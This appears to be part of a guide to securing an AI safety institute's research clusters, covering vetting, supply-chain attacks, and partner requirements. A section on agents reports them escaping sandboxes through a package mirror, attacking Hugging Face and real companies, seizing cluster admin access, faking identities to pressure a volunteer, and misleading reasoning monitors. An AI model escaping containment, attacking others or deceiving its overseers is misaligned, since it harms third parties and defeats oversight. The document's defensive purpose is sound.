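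Monitoring people's private lives costs more and would probably find little. *Fixing Insider Threats in the AI Supply Chain* proposes screening applicants for "dark personality traits" such as emotional coldness, and monitoring staff for stress, money problems and late work. Stress and late work are common before a conference deadline, so this monitoring might flag half a research team. People who expect their employer to treat stress as a warning sign will hide it, and the institute then loses the chance to help someone a recruiter might approach.

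Vetting also affects whom an institute can hire. Questions about foreign contacts most affect people with family abroad, and many AI researchers work outside the country where they grew up. The law also restricts vetting. OpenAI's advert says that it will consider qualified applicants with criminal records, as California's fair-chance laws require. Gekker and colleagues favour deeper checks, but warn that strict personnel security can slow research, put off talented people and leave too much depending on one person. Three of them work for a company that sells security assessments to AI developers, and they disclose that the paper's recommendations could expand its market. An institute can limit these problems by checking everyone's identity and work history, but asking about money and foreign ties only when someone will have access to its most sensitive material, which few people need.

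Whistleblowers may suffer most from close monitoring. A researcher who believes her institute is hiding a dangerous test result might copy documents to show a regulator, and monitoring software can't distinguish this from theft. Compartments make it less likely that anyone outside the project learns of the result. Anthropic published an updated policy in March 2026 on reporting breaches of its safety rules and protecting those who report them. It adds reporting channels and lets employees ask informally whether something might be a breach.

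A small institute can name a board member or an outside lawyer whom staff can write to with concerns, and prevent the monitoring team from reading those messages. It should also tell staff what it records. The chemist would know from her first day that the institute logs every time she opens one of the 60 questions but doesn't read her private messages.

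## How can outside attackers be given fewer ways in?

An outsider doesn't need to bribe or trick anyone on the chemistry project if the cluster has a web page that runs code for whoever finds it. A cluster's attack surface is all the points at which an attacker could try to get in. An institute can shrink it by closing the points it doesn't need and putting a login in front of the rest. The usual ones on a research cluster are these:

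| Entry point | What usually goes wrong | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Dashboards and notebooks (web pages for watching jobs or running code) | They have no login, and the internet can reach them | One gateway that checks identity first |
| Login servers | They accept passwords, or keys that never expire | Security keys, and certificates that last a day |
| Cloud storage | One setting makes a folder public | A ban on public access across the organisation |
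| Management controllers | They keep factory passwords and share a network with users' jobs | A separate network for administrators |
| Researchers' laptops | Malware acts through the owner's open session | Managed devices and short sessions |
| Tokens (strings that programs use to log in) | Someone leaves a permanent one in code or a log | Short-lived credentials |
| Packages and model files | A download contains hostile code | An internal mirror |

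Mistakes in storage settings are hard to spot because every job still runs. For example, a researcher who wants to share one folder of results may make the whole storage area public. Google Cloud offers a perimeter around stored data that is meant to stop attackers from taking data out even if they have valid credentials.

Someone who takes over a server's management controller can bypass the login rules on the server itself. An institute that rents bare-metal servers usually can't inspect the controllers' network, so it should ask the provider whether other customers' servers can reach the controllers, and whether the provider reinstalls the firmware before giving a server to a new customer.

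### The attacks on Ray clusters

Ray is an open-source framework that spreads a program over many servers. For years, its dashboard and the interface for submitting jobs had no login, so anyone who could connect to them could run code on the cluster.

Attackers used this from September 2023 to March 2024 in a campaign called ShadowRay. MITRE's *ShadowRay* lists education, cryptocurrency and biopharma among the targeted sectors. Oligo Security, which uncovered the campaign, reported thousands of exposed servers. In November 2025, Oligo's *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) described a second campaign by different attackers, which may have begun in September 2024. When that report came out, more than 230,000 Ray servers were reachable from the internet, but some were decoys, and the researchers confirmed only a portion as vulnerable or compromised. Oligo sells software that detects such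 attacks, so it has an interest in the problem looking large.

The attackers mainly wanted computing time to mine cryptocurrency, and they often used only about 60% of a cluster's processors to avoid notice. But they could also read whatever the cluster's jobs could read. One server was attached to shared storage that held 240 gigabytes of compressed source code, models and datasets. Lumelsky and Elbaz also found database passwords and cloud keys in the settings of running jobs. If a safety institute had attached storage holding its CBRN questions to such a cluster, the attackers could have taken those too.

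A firewall or a login would have kept these attackers out. Ray's developers say the missing login is not a flaw, because they intend Ray only for strictly controlled networks. According to Ray's security guidance, the software runs whatever code it receives, and users must enforce isolation outside Ray. This arrangement is reasonable if users know about it, but the number of exposed servers suggests that many don't.

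Ray's *Token Authentication* explains that version 2.52.0 added a login, which is off by default. Everyone uses the same fixed token, which keeps strangers out but has the weaknesses of any shared password.

### One gateway for every internal web tool

An institute can put all its dashboards and notebooks behind a single gateway, so that it doesn't have to rely on each tool's own login. When the researcher wants to check on her job, it works like this:

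1. She opens the dashboard's address in her browser and reaches the gateway. A firewall blocks every other route to the dashboard.
2. The gateway sends her to the institute's login page, where she touches her hardware security key, which won't respond to a fake page.
3. The gateway checks for a certificate that the institute has installed on her laptop.
4. It looks up whether she may use this dashboard, and starts a session that ends after a few hours.
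5. It passes her requests to the dashboard and logs them under her name.

AWS offers a narrower version for Ray. Its service checks the user's identity, confirms that she created the cluster, and gives her a link with a short-lived token that works only for that cluster's dashboard. A colleague on another project would need his own permission.

Login servers can sit behind a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection that only approved users can open. A VPN alone protects web tools less well, because someone who gets onto the network can try every dashboard on it. Google Cloud therefore recommends basing access on the user's identity and the state of their device, wherever they connect from.

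The gateway has to be convenient. Researchers often start a notebook for one afternoon, and if registering it takes a week, somebody will open it to the internet instead. The cluster's standard job template can register each notebook automatically. The gateway also needs to be patched promptly, since it is now the most useful target for an attacker. The gateway doesn't stop a program already running on a node from connecting to the dashboard directly, so the policies between projects have to block those connections.

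### The laptop as a way in

A dashboard can be vulnerable even when the internet can't reach it, because the browser of someone who has access can carry an attacker's request past the firewall. *U.S. CISA adds a Ray-Project Ray flaw* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Ray before version 2.52.0 had weak protection against such attacks, and gives the flaw's severity as 9.4 out of 10. On 17 August 2026, CISA added it to its list of flaws that attackers are using, which already included another Ray flaw.

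The institute therefore has to secure the laptops as well as the cluster. Device management software encrypts each laptop's disk, installs updates within a few days, and lets an administrator erase a lost machine. If a laptop falls too far behind on updates, the gateway stops accepting its certificate. These measures don't stop malware that runs on an up-to-date laptop while the owner is logged in. Short sessions limit how long such malware can work, and administrators can reduce the risk of infection by using a second laptop with no email on it.

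### LiteLLM and the stolen publishing keys

LiteLLM is a popular Python library that lets one program send questions to models from many developers. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of it on PyPI, the main public store of Python packages. The malware collected passwords, keys and files from each machine that installed it and sent them to the attackers.

People and automated systems downloaded these versions more than 119,000 times, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026). Many of those downloads were probably repeats by the same automated systems. OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) later reported that the attack reached more than 2,500 organisations, but an AI system wrote that summary and the figure needs checking.

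The accounts also disagree about how long the malicious versions were available. *Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), says about 40 minutes, while PyPI measured 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. The longer figure fits the number of downloads better. At LiteLLM's usual rate of about 1,700 installs a minute, 40 minutes would have produced only 68,000 downloads, even if every user had fetched the newest version.

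Attackers compromised Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers ran each time they built the library. Dholakia and Jaff name three missing controls. The developers always fetched the latest version of Trivy instead of fixing it to a known one, all the build steps shared one environment, and that environment held permanent keys for publishing new releases. The compromised scanner could therefore read those keys, which it didn't need.

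Short-lived credentials give attackers less time to use a stolen credential. A program proves its identity to a token service and receives a token that expires soon afterwards, often within an hour. A project can use this method to publish releases on PyPI without storing a key, and a job on a research cluster can use it to open a dataset. A thief who finds the token in a log the next day can't use it, but malware running while the token is valid still can.

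Some keys have no short-lived version, such as the one a developer issues for testing its unreleased model. The institute can keep that key in an internal service that forwards requests to the developer, so that jobs never have access to it. LiteLLM is itself often used to run such a service. The service keeps keys out of dozens of home directories but puts them all in one program, which the institute must therefore update carefully.

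### An internal package mirror

An internal mirror is a server that holds approved copies of outside packages. Nodes install only from the mirror and have no route to PyPI. Three rules make it useful:

- **Exact versions.** A lock file lists the version and hash of every package a project uses, and the installer rejects anything that differs. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installs had no fixed version and took whatever was newest. Users of LiteLLM's official container were safe because it fixes its versions, according to METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*, a notice from a Turkish university.
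- **A waiting period.** The mirror ignores any release less than, for example, three days old. PyPI had quarantined the malicious LiteLLM versions long before then.
- **Fewer packages.** On 11 May 2026, attackers published a malicious version of Mistral's official Python package. LiteLLM connects to Mistral's models without that package, so LiteLLM's *Security Update* could report that the attack had not affected it.

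Waiting works only if somebody else finds the malware first. In the LiteLLM case, 13 users reported it, and the first report came 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload. Malware that does nothing noticeable for a week would get past a three-day wait. Waiting also delays urgent fixes, so PyPI advises pairing it with a scanner that lets security updates through at once.

The mirror should host model files too. Files in some older formats can run code when loaded, so code hidden in a model from a public website could do anything the researcher's account can do. Newer formats such as safetensors hold only numbers and their labels. The mirror can refuse files in the unsafe formats or convert them in a sandbox before anyone opens them.

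### Blocking outgoing connections, and OpenAI's design

Malware that gets onto a node still has to send what it steals to the attackers. A cluster that blocks every outgoing connection except those on a short list would have stopped the LiteLLM malware from doing this, unless the attackers' server was on the list.

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024), an early public account of a frontier developer's research clusters, describes how the company limits access to them. The clusters run Kubernetes on Microsoft's cloud, and researchers reach them through a VPN. Private links connect the clusters to cloud services without crossing the internet, which keeps the list of permitted connections short. Access to storage that holds model weights needs approval from several people and expires unless renewed. Automated checks compare the clusters' settings with the approved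 ones, usually several times a day, so a port opened for a quick test should not stay open for long.

OpenAI also had GPT-4 suggest the narrowest role that would give a user the requested access, because people who can't find the right role tend to request a broad one. A person could still reject the suggestion. The account says an outside firm tested the environment, but it gives no results and deliberately omits how OpenAI detects intruders. It is therefore a useful list of controls but weak evidence of how well they worked.

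Attackers can still use sites on a list of permitted connections. In the second Ray campaign, attackers delivered malware through GitLab and then GitHub, two code-hosting sites that many research clusters have to allow. Some of their mining traffic used the same port as ordinary encrypted web traffic. The list should therefore name exact destinations, and nodes should get outside code from the internal mirror. The mirror can also fail. GitLab (2026) traces the July 2026 escape of an OpenAI agent from its test environment to a flaw in a package proxy on the permitted list.

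OpenAI has since changed its requirements. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) says that an attacker who takes over one job or one supporting service should no longer be able to reach the internet or another internal network through that alone. For a package mirror, this could mean using two machines, an outer one that downloads files and an inner one that serves them to the nodes and has no internet connection. The company also removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced permanent privileges. It reports "great cost and delays to frontier research", and many jobs were still paused when it wrote the paper. A small institute can adopt most of the 2024 controls because they are largely settings, but the newer ones require rebuilding parts of the cluster.

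### Patching a busy cluster

Administrators delay updates because most interrupt somebody's work. A new kernel needs a restart, and restarting one node can stop a training run that spans eight. GPU drivers, network drivers and kernels also have to be compatible, so a security fix for one may require changes to the others. Few researchers will agree to an outage before a conference deadline.

Rolling replacement patches one node at a time, without taking the whole cluster down. The scheduler stops sending new jobs to a node and lets the current ones finish. The node then restarts from a fresh, patched system image. The next node is taken out only after this one passes a short test and returns to service, so an update that breaks something affects only one node.

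If each of the institute's 16 eight-GPU servers needs two hours to reinstall and test, replacing them one at a time uses 256 GPU-hours, the same as shutting them all down for two hours. With rolling replacement, though, researchers can use 15 servers throughout.

Waiting for jobs to end takes the most time. If a job can run for 24 hours, replacing one server could take up to 26 hours, and replacing all 16 one at a time could take more than 17 days. That is too long for a flaw that attackers are already using. CISA gave US federal agencies three days to patch the Ray flaw, according to The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch*. The institute could meet that deadline by replacing eight servers at a time, which takes at most 52 hours but takes up to half the cluster offline. This is much easier if training programs save a checkpoint every hour, because an administrator can then stop them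 early and lose at most an hour's work. In an emergency, the institute should first block access to the vulnerable service, which takes minutes, and patch it afterwards.

Researchers often install Ray inside their own containers, so administrators don't update it when they install new system images. The institute needs a scanner that lists the packages in each container and a rule that rejects old versions after a set date.

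### Why not disconnect the cluster?

Disconnecting a cluster from outside networks removes most of the entry points in the table, but few research groups could work that way. They install new packages every week, download open-weight models, and test models that run only on a developer's servers. The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for "advanced AI"* reports OpenAI's argument that models must be accessible online to be useful, including for research. Remote colleagues would have to travel to the machines, and a rented cluster is hard to disconnect because its users reach it over the internet.

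The institute would probably have to buy its own hardware. At the H100 prices quoted earlier, the GPUs for one eight-GPU server would cost $240,000 to $320,000, not including the rest of the server or a locked room. Someone would also have to check each package, model and patch and carry it in on a drive. If researchers need ten deliveries a week and each takes half an hour, that is 260 hours a year. Patches would arrive late, so the software would usually be older than on the connected cluster. The drives are also a risk because they can bring malware in and carry the questions out.

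For the 60 questions, a reserved server that can reach only the inner mirror and the project's storage gives much of the same protection at a lower cost. Undisclosed exploits are easier to take offline, because checking that a file still crashes an image viewer doesn't need a GPU and can be done on an ordinary computer with its network hardware removed.

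## What changes when the program being run is an AI agent?

The controls described so far mostly assume that people decide what a program on the cluster does. A researcher writes a script, and a colleague can read it before it runs. An AI agent chooses its own steps. A model writes a command, software on the node executes it and returns the output, and the model uses that output to write the next command. Some of the test runs described below lasted up to 34 hours, according to Anthropic. Nobody can review the commands before the run starts, because the model writes them during the run.

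Safety institutes also run agents in conditions that raise the risk. To measure how much a model could help an attacker, they may give it exploit tools, tell it to break into a practice target, and switch off the filters that normally block such work. They run its commands in a sandbox to limit its access to other systems, as AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* explains. They then depend on the sandbox to contain a program whose task is to get past security.

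### Is an agent an insider?

Suppose the chemistry researcher asks an agent to fix the program that scores her 60 questions. If the agent runs under her account, it can open every file she can, and the logs record its actions as hers. Thiergart argues that security teams should treat models as "novel types of insider threats" and that personnel security should cover them. The comparison works fairly well because an agent can be careless with its access, and an outsider can turn it against the institute by hiding instructions in a file or web page it reads (prompt injection).

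The usual defences against insiders work less well against an AI agent. It has no criminal record to check, and the threat of prison does not deter it. An institute may also run hundreds of copies at once, so the same fault can appear in all of them. But agents are easier to study than employees. An institute can record everything an agent does, then rerun it from any point with one detail changed.

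### What an agent learned from inside AISI's sandbox

In April 2026, AISI published a test of how much an agent could find out about its environment. Its staff put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on their research platform and told it to learn as much as it could about how and why they had deployed it. They blocked outside network access except through internal proxies to language models.

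According to AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, the agent identified the institute by name and worked out an employee's full name. The staff had left several clues visible:

- Domain names in the network settings and security certificates referred to AISI.
- The container's settings included an employee's username.
- Hardware identifiers and version numbers revealed the cloud provider.
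- One request returned the names of more than a thousand fine-tuned models, from which the agent reconstructed a timeline of AISI's research.

AISI then added a proxy to hide its internal addresses and replaced the real access keys in the sandbox with dummies. It tightened the sandbox after each round, but the agent repeatedly recovered the same information in other ways.

The agent was told to look, so the test doesn't show how often an agent with another task would do the same. It does show that an agent can learn a lot from names alone, just as other users can from a revealing job name. Removing every clue may not improve the test, because an unusually empty environment can make a model suspect it is being tested, and the model may then behave differently.

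### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software flaws. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

The test containers had no direct internet access, but they could reach an internal package mirror, which OpenAI assumed would give agents packages and nothing else. Previously unknown flaws in the mirror's software let them reach the internet through it. OpenAI gives this timeline in its technical report:

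- **26 May:** Agents had reached the internet through the mirror. An internal team noticed some disallowed access around this time.
- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to ExploitGym. On-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop, a decision that Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also highlights.
- **5 July:** Responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the mirror. They took it offline and rebuilt it, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July.
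- **8 July:** Agents reached the internet through the rebuilt mirror.
- **11–13 July:** Agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's live systems. They ran code on 41 of the workers that process its datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.
- **19–20 July:** A new alert led OpenAI to investigate, and it connected its agents to the break-in that Hugging Face had announced on 16 July. OpenAI disclosed this on 21 July.

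METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that roughly 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant the runs to be separate. For METR's independent investigation, three people spent a total of six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at 7–13 July, according to the copy of their account in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The evidence about the missed warnings in May and June therefore comes mainly from OpenAI.

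For anyone with a shared cluster, the damage inside OpenAI matters as much as the attack on Hugging Face. On 19 July, agents gained administrator access to a Kubernetes cluster in the company's research infrastructure and obtained tokens for the service that holds its passwords and keys. OpenAI says the incident did not affect customer data, but if a set of CBRN questions had been stored on that cluster, the agents could probably have accessed it.

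Impossible tasks seem to have contributed. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents went to Hugging Face to look for the answers.

OpenAI removed the mirror from this research environment and now requires risky code to run in virtual machines behind two independent layers of network controls. It bans direct and indirect internet access for this code, except through a cached service for specific work. Staff who receive a severe alert must pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, but it made this estimate after it knew what to look for.

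### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic found three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to find a piece of text hidden on another machine. Irregular, an outside company, provided the test environment.

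The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, and both companies thought this was true. A misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the results:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.
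- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems during the hour or so that it was online.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

The two victims that Anthropic had managed to contact by 30 July had not noticed the attacks. The office of US Rep. Casar pointed out in a letter to Anthropic that the earliest incident then known, from April, had gone undetected for about three months. Anthropic later found an incident from January that it had missed in its first search. It says it then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. It has also agreed to an independent investigation by METR.

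In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment. After further tests, it concluded that the models had also been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured continuing. It still thinks none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks partners who test models with reduced safeguards to block internet access by default, keep access keys outside the sandbox and verify the configuration before every evaluation. It also asks that a monitor watch each run and end it if the model goes out of scope. Anthropic says it follows the same rules.

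### AISI's own incident

AISI had an incident in the same month, although no agents escaped its sandbox. It had given agents internet access so they could download tools, and had assumed they would use it only for the exercise. Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of 122 runs took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent created fake identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code, but the volunteer refused. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says staff stopped every run within about an hour of the first alert and found no resulting harm. AISI now requires a justification for internet access and is adding monitoring that can block actions during a run. According to its list of posts, AISI published an update on 1 October about its security changes and remaining work.

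It is unclear whether newer models will behave better. Anthropic simulated one of its incidents and found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But in AISI's September simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than the company's earlier models. An institute should therefore design its cluster assuming that some agents will test its restrictions.

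### Keeping agent tests away from sensitive data

The most important change is to keep sensitive data off any network that hosts agent tests. The sensitive data and the tests should have separate storage, administrator accounts and package mirrors, because OpenAI's agents moved through a service that many jobs shared. The evidence is fairly strong, since those agents became administrators of a real research cluster, but nobody has published a comparison with a fully separated cluster. Anthropic's tests ran on separate infrastructure, but its agents did not test that separation because they had an open route to the internet and no need to attack Anthropic.

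Separation may cost less than a second GPU cluster. When an agent uses a model on a developer's servers, the sandbox only has to execute commands, which an ordinary rented machine can do. If the model runs on the institute's own GPUs, the sandbox can connect to it through a single gateway that carries only the model's inputs and outputs.

Each agent run should also have its own identity, with fewer permissions than the person who started it. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, recommends that permissions only narrow as one agent delegates to another. The researcher's agent might be able to read her scoring program but none of her questions, and any helper it starts might get only one folder of that program. Separate identities make the logs clearer and let staff cut off one run without stopping the others.

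The evidence for separate identities is weaker. Many of OpenAI's jobs shared one credential for the mirror, and agents used it to build their first message board without exploiting any flaw. But OpenAI removed that credential from new jobs on 5 and 6 July, and agents were back on the internet by 8 July. Separate identities would probably have helped investigators more than hindered the agents.

Agents should hold no standing credentials, meaning keys that keep working after a run ends. In the OpenAI incident, agents used exposed keys to get into Hugging Face and then collected more keys there. Inside OpenAI, agents in a separate run on 19 July found key material left over from the earlier activity and used it to regain administrator access to the mirror. The internal service that keeps developers' keys away from ordinary jobs can do the same for agents. An institute should also replace every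 key that an agent might have seen before it resumes testing.

Testing the boundary has the clearest support for catching configuration mistakes. Anthropic says that checking the internet routes beforehand would have helped reveal its open connection. A short script can run inside the sandbox before each test and try to reach:

1. a harmless outside website;
2. the storage that holds the 60 questions;
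3. the cluster's control plane;
4. another run's files;
5. the model that the agent needs.

The first four attempts should fail and the fifth should succeed. Without the fifth, a script with no working network connection would report that the sandbox was sealed. If any result is wrong, the test doesn't start. The script should also be repeated during long runs, since someone may change a network setting partway through.

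This script would probably not have caught OpenAI's problem, because the direct connection was closed. Finding a route through the mirror requires attacking the mirror itself. Anthropic asks its partners to have the model try to escape first, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. A small institute could do this whenever it adopts a stronger model or adds a service the sandbox can reach. It should also check that every task has a solution, as Anthropic and AISI now advise.

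Staff also need a rule for what to do when an alert arrives. Two weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI received an alert and let the test continue. A safer rule is to pause the run before investigating, which usually loses a few hours of computing. The alerts that exposed the OpenAI and AISI incidents came from network traffic and account activity. Records of these don't depend on the model's description of what it is doing, which can be misleading. Anthropic found that a monitor that reads models' reasoning after a run would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led the monitor to treat the systems as simulated.

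Sometimes an agent has to read the sensitive material, for example in a test of whether it can turn the chemistry notes into a workable plan. The institute can copy only the notes needed for that task to a reserved machine with no internet access, run the model there, and wipe the machine afterwards. If the model runs only on a developer's servers, the institute first needs the same promise about the notes that it would need for a closed workspace.

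## What do governments and AI developers expect of a research partner?

An institute can choose its own controls for the 60 chemistry questions, but a partner that gives it access to a model or dataset will also set conditions. Developers put theirs in access agreements, and governments put theirs in contracts and grants. There is no common standard, so an institute with several partners may have to meet different conditions for each.

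### What developers may ask for

The most detailed public proposal for a common list comes from RUSI, a British defence and security think tank. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, drew on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts, including staff from frontier developers and evaluation companies. They use three access levels:

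- **AL1 (black-box):** the evaluator sends questions, sees the answers and gets basic documentation.
- **AL2 (grey-box):** the evaluator also gets a partial view of the model's internals, such as the probability it gives each possible next word, and may be able to fine-tune it.
- **AL3 (white-box):** the evaluator gets the weights, the training data and the developer's internal documents.

The chemistry researcher needs only AL1 to score a model on her 60 questions, but she needs AL2 to find out whether fine-tuning would remove the model's refusals.

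The framework has seven categories of risk. Model theft includes copying the weights and training an imitation on the model's answers. Capability reconstruction means learning enough about the developer's methods to build something similar. Model manipulation changes the model itself, while a jailbreak only gets around its safeguards. The other three are accidental exposure, credential compromise, and access persistence, or access that stays open after it should have ended. The matrix adds a column for weaponisation, a possible result of the other risks.

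Hurel and colleagues then rate how much each type of access contributes to each risk. A high rating means the attack would be significantly harder without that access.

| What the evaluator can reach | Risks rated high |
|---|---|
| Questions and answers | Jailbreaks |
| Model internals, read only | Model theft, accidental exposure |
| Model internals, with permission to change them | Model manipulation, jailbreaks, weaponisation, access persistence |
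| System settings | None |
| Training data | Capability reconstruction, accidental exposure |
| Evaluation data and results | Accidental exposure |
| Tools and outside connections | Access persistence |
| Computing infrastructure | Credential compromise, access persistence |

An institute may hold evaluation data and run computing infrastructure, so it should pay particular attention to both. Infrastructure has high ratings because its credentials are valuable and access to it is hard to detect and revoke. This is a reason to put short-lived credentials and prompt account closure near the top of the list.

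Hurel and colleagues rate the contribution of evaluation data to weaponisation as low, because they treat the data mainly as information about a developer's model, such as a record of where its safeguards fail. But the notes on the 60 questions could help someone make a weapon without any model, so the institute should keep its own grade for them, whatever their rating in the matrix.

### From the first request to the last deletion

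The framework also lists technical, procedural and contractual controls for each risk. A developer could apply them when the researcher asks to test an unreleased model.

Before granting access, the developer assesses the institute's security and screens the people who will use the model. The agreement limits the work to a defined test. It bans the institute from collecting the model's answers to train an imitation model and may include a non-compete clause on intellectual property.

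During the test, the researcher logs in with a hardware key, and her account can access only the functions the test needs. The developer logs her sessions and may review her pattern of questions. The institute needs a written policy on how it stores and sends transcripts and how long it keeps them. For deeper access, she may have to work in a trusted execution environment (TEE) or in an environment that doesn't allow exports.

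If the model turns out to have a dangerous capability, the research partner has to tell the developer within an agreed number of hours. The partner also has to report any breach or accidental exposure. In return, the agreement can include a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action over research done in good faith.

When the test ends, her credentials expire automatically, both sides check for dormant accounts, and the institute destroys the data it agreed to destroy. Destruction is easiest if the institute encrypted the transcripts from the start, because it can then delete the key.

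Hurel and colleagues assign all the technical controls to developers and most of the others to developers and evaluators jointly. This division is reasonable for a small institute, because the developer builds the access system and can reuse it for the next evaluator. The institute still has to train its staff, protect its laptops and manage its own accounts.

The ratings are expert judgements, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative. Some of the threats are hypothetical, and few companies disclose incidents that could confirm them. The study covers only closed models, so it gives no advice on an open-weight checkpoint that the institute has trained not to refuse. It also leaves out access by government regulators and law enforcement. Google supported the project and would benefit from terms that suit developers, although the paper states its views are not necessarily Google's. An institute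 can use the list to prepare for negotiations but shouldn't assume that any particular developer has adopted it.

### Law, contract and guidance

Government rules bind an institute in different ways. A law, such as US law on Restricted Data, applies to everyone it covers, whether or not they agreed to it. A contract binds those who sign it. Guidance is not binding by itself, but becomes binding if a contract cites it.

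| Rule | What it is | When it binds a non-profit institute |
|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-171 | US guidance on protecting sensitive unclassified data | When a contract or grant cites it |
| CMMC | US programme for checking defence contractors' security | When a defence contract or subcontract requires it |
| NIST's guidance on high-performance computing | US guidance written for clusters | Only if a contract cites it |
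| Cyber Essentials | UK security certificate | When a contract or partner requires it |
| UK personnel clearance | Government vetting of individuals | When a particular role requires it |
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Voluntary code for developers of general-purpose models | Not directly, unless the institute provides such a model and signs |

### US rules for unclassified data

Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is government information that isn't secret but that a law or policy still requires to be protected, commonly technical drawings for a defence contract. The 60 questions aren't CUI if the institute wrote them independently, no matter how dangerous they are. They could be CUI if the institute wrote them for an agency under a contract that requires the marking.

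NIST SP 800-171 sets out how organisations outside the government should protect CUI. Defence contracts still use its second revision, although NIST published a third in 2024. Two of the second revision's 110 requirements matter especially on a GPU cluster. One is to prevent unintended transfers through shared resources, which covers data left in GPU memory. The other is to encrypt CUI in transit unless physical safeguards protect it. An institute might be able to rely on that exception for unencrypted RDMA traffic inside a locked room, but it would have to justify this to its assessor.

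SP 800-171 is about confidentiality. Full compliance would therefore give little assurance that nobody could alter the answer key.

NIST's 2024 guidance on high-performance computing, which divides a cluster into four zones, fits research systems better. In 2025 NIST published a draft that adapts its general catalogue of security controls to such systems. An institute can use both documents to explain to an assessor why a compute node can't be run like an office laptop, but neither is binding by itself.

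The US Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War, checks its contractors through the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). Level 1 requires basic safeguards for ordinary non-public contract information. Level 2 requires contractors to follow NIST SP 800-171 to protect controlled unclassified information (CUI). Level 3 adds a government assessment.

The department has put much of this checking on hold. Self-assessments began on 10 November 2025, and assessments by outside firms were due to spread a year later. The department suspended that second phase, citing its cost and bureaucracy (Mondaq's *Department Of War Immediately Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements*). According to National Law Review's *CMMC Phase 2*, the suspension dates from 13 July 2026, and new contracts may now require only self-assessments at Levels 1 and 2. Contracting officers were told in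 a memo of 3 September to remove requirements for outside assessments (MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*). In late October the review's task force outlined short- and medium-term changes (Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026)), and the pause was still in place at a congressional hearing on 18 November.

The pause changes who checks the controls, but contractors must still have them, and falsely claiming to have them can be expensive. On 3 November two aerospace contractors agreed to pay $13 million to settle allegations that they had claimed payment while knowing that they fell short of their contracts' security terms. The government accused the companies of lacking written security plans, among other things, but did not allege that anyone had broken in, according to Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False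 Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026). An institute with a defence contract should therefore score itself honestly, even if the score is low.

In the same case, the government alleged that one of the companies' cloud providers did not meet the equivalent of FedRAMP Moderate, a US government baseline for cloud security. An institute that puts defence-related CUI on a rented GPU cluster may have to show that its provider meets that baseline, and many small GPU clouds probably can't.

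Cost is the main complaint about the programme. The head of a five-person company told the hearing that the company had been quoted just under $200,000 to prepare for Level 2, pay an assessor and fix any problems. That is one quote from a witness who wanted the rules changed, so it is a poor basis for a budget. Universities have complained too. *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review* (Cummings, 2026) reports that the higher-education technology association asked for more flexible requirements and better access to the department's compliance experts.

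Witnesses also said that unclear markings force companies to protect a whole package of data when only a small part is sensitive. An institute can avoid some of this unnecessary work by asking the agency, before signing, exactly which files will be CUI. If only the 60 questions qualify, the institute can apply the extra requirements only to the reserved server and leave the other 340 questions on the shared cluster.

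Some contractors may still face outside assessments during the pause, because it limits what the department asks for and a larger contractor can still set its own terms for subcontractors. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports that most respondents to an industry survey by Redspin, which sells these assessments, already had Level 2 certification or were still working towards it.

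### UK certificates and clearances

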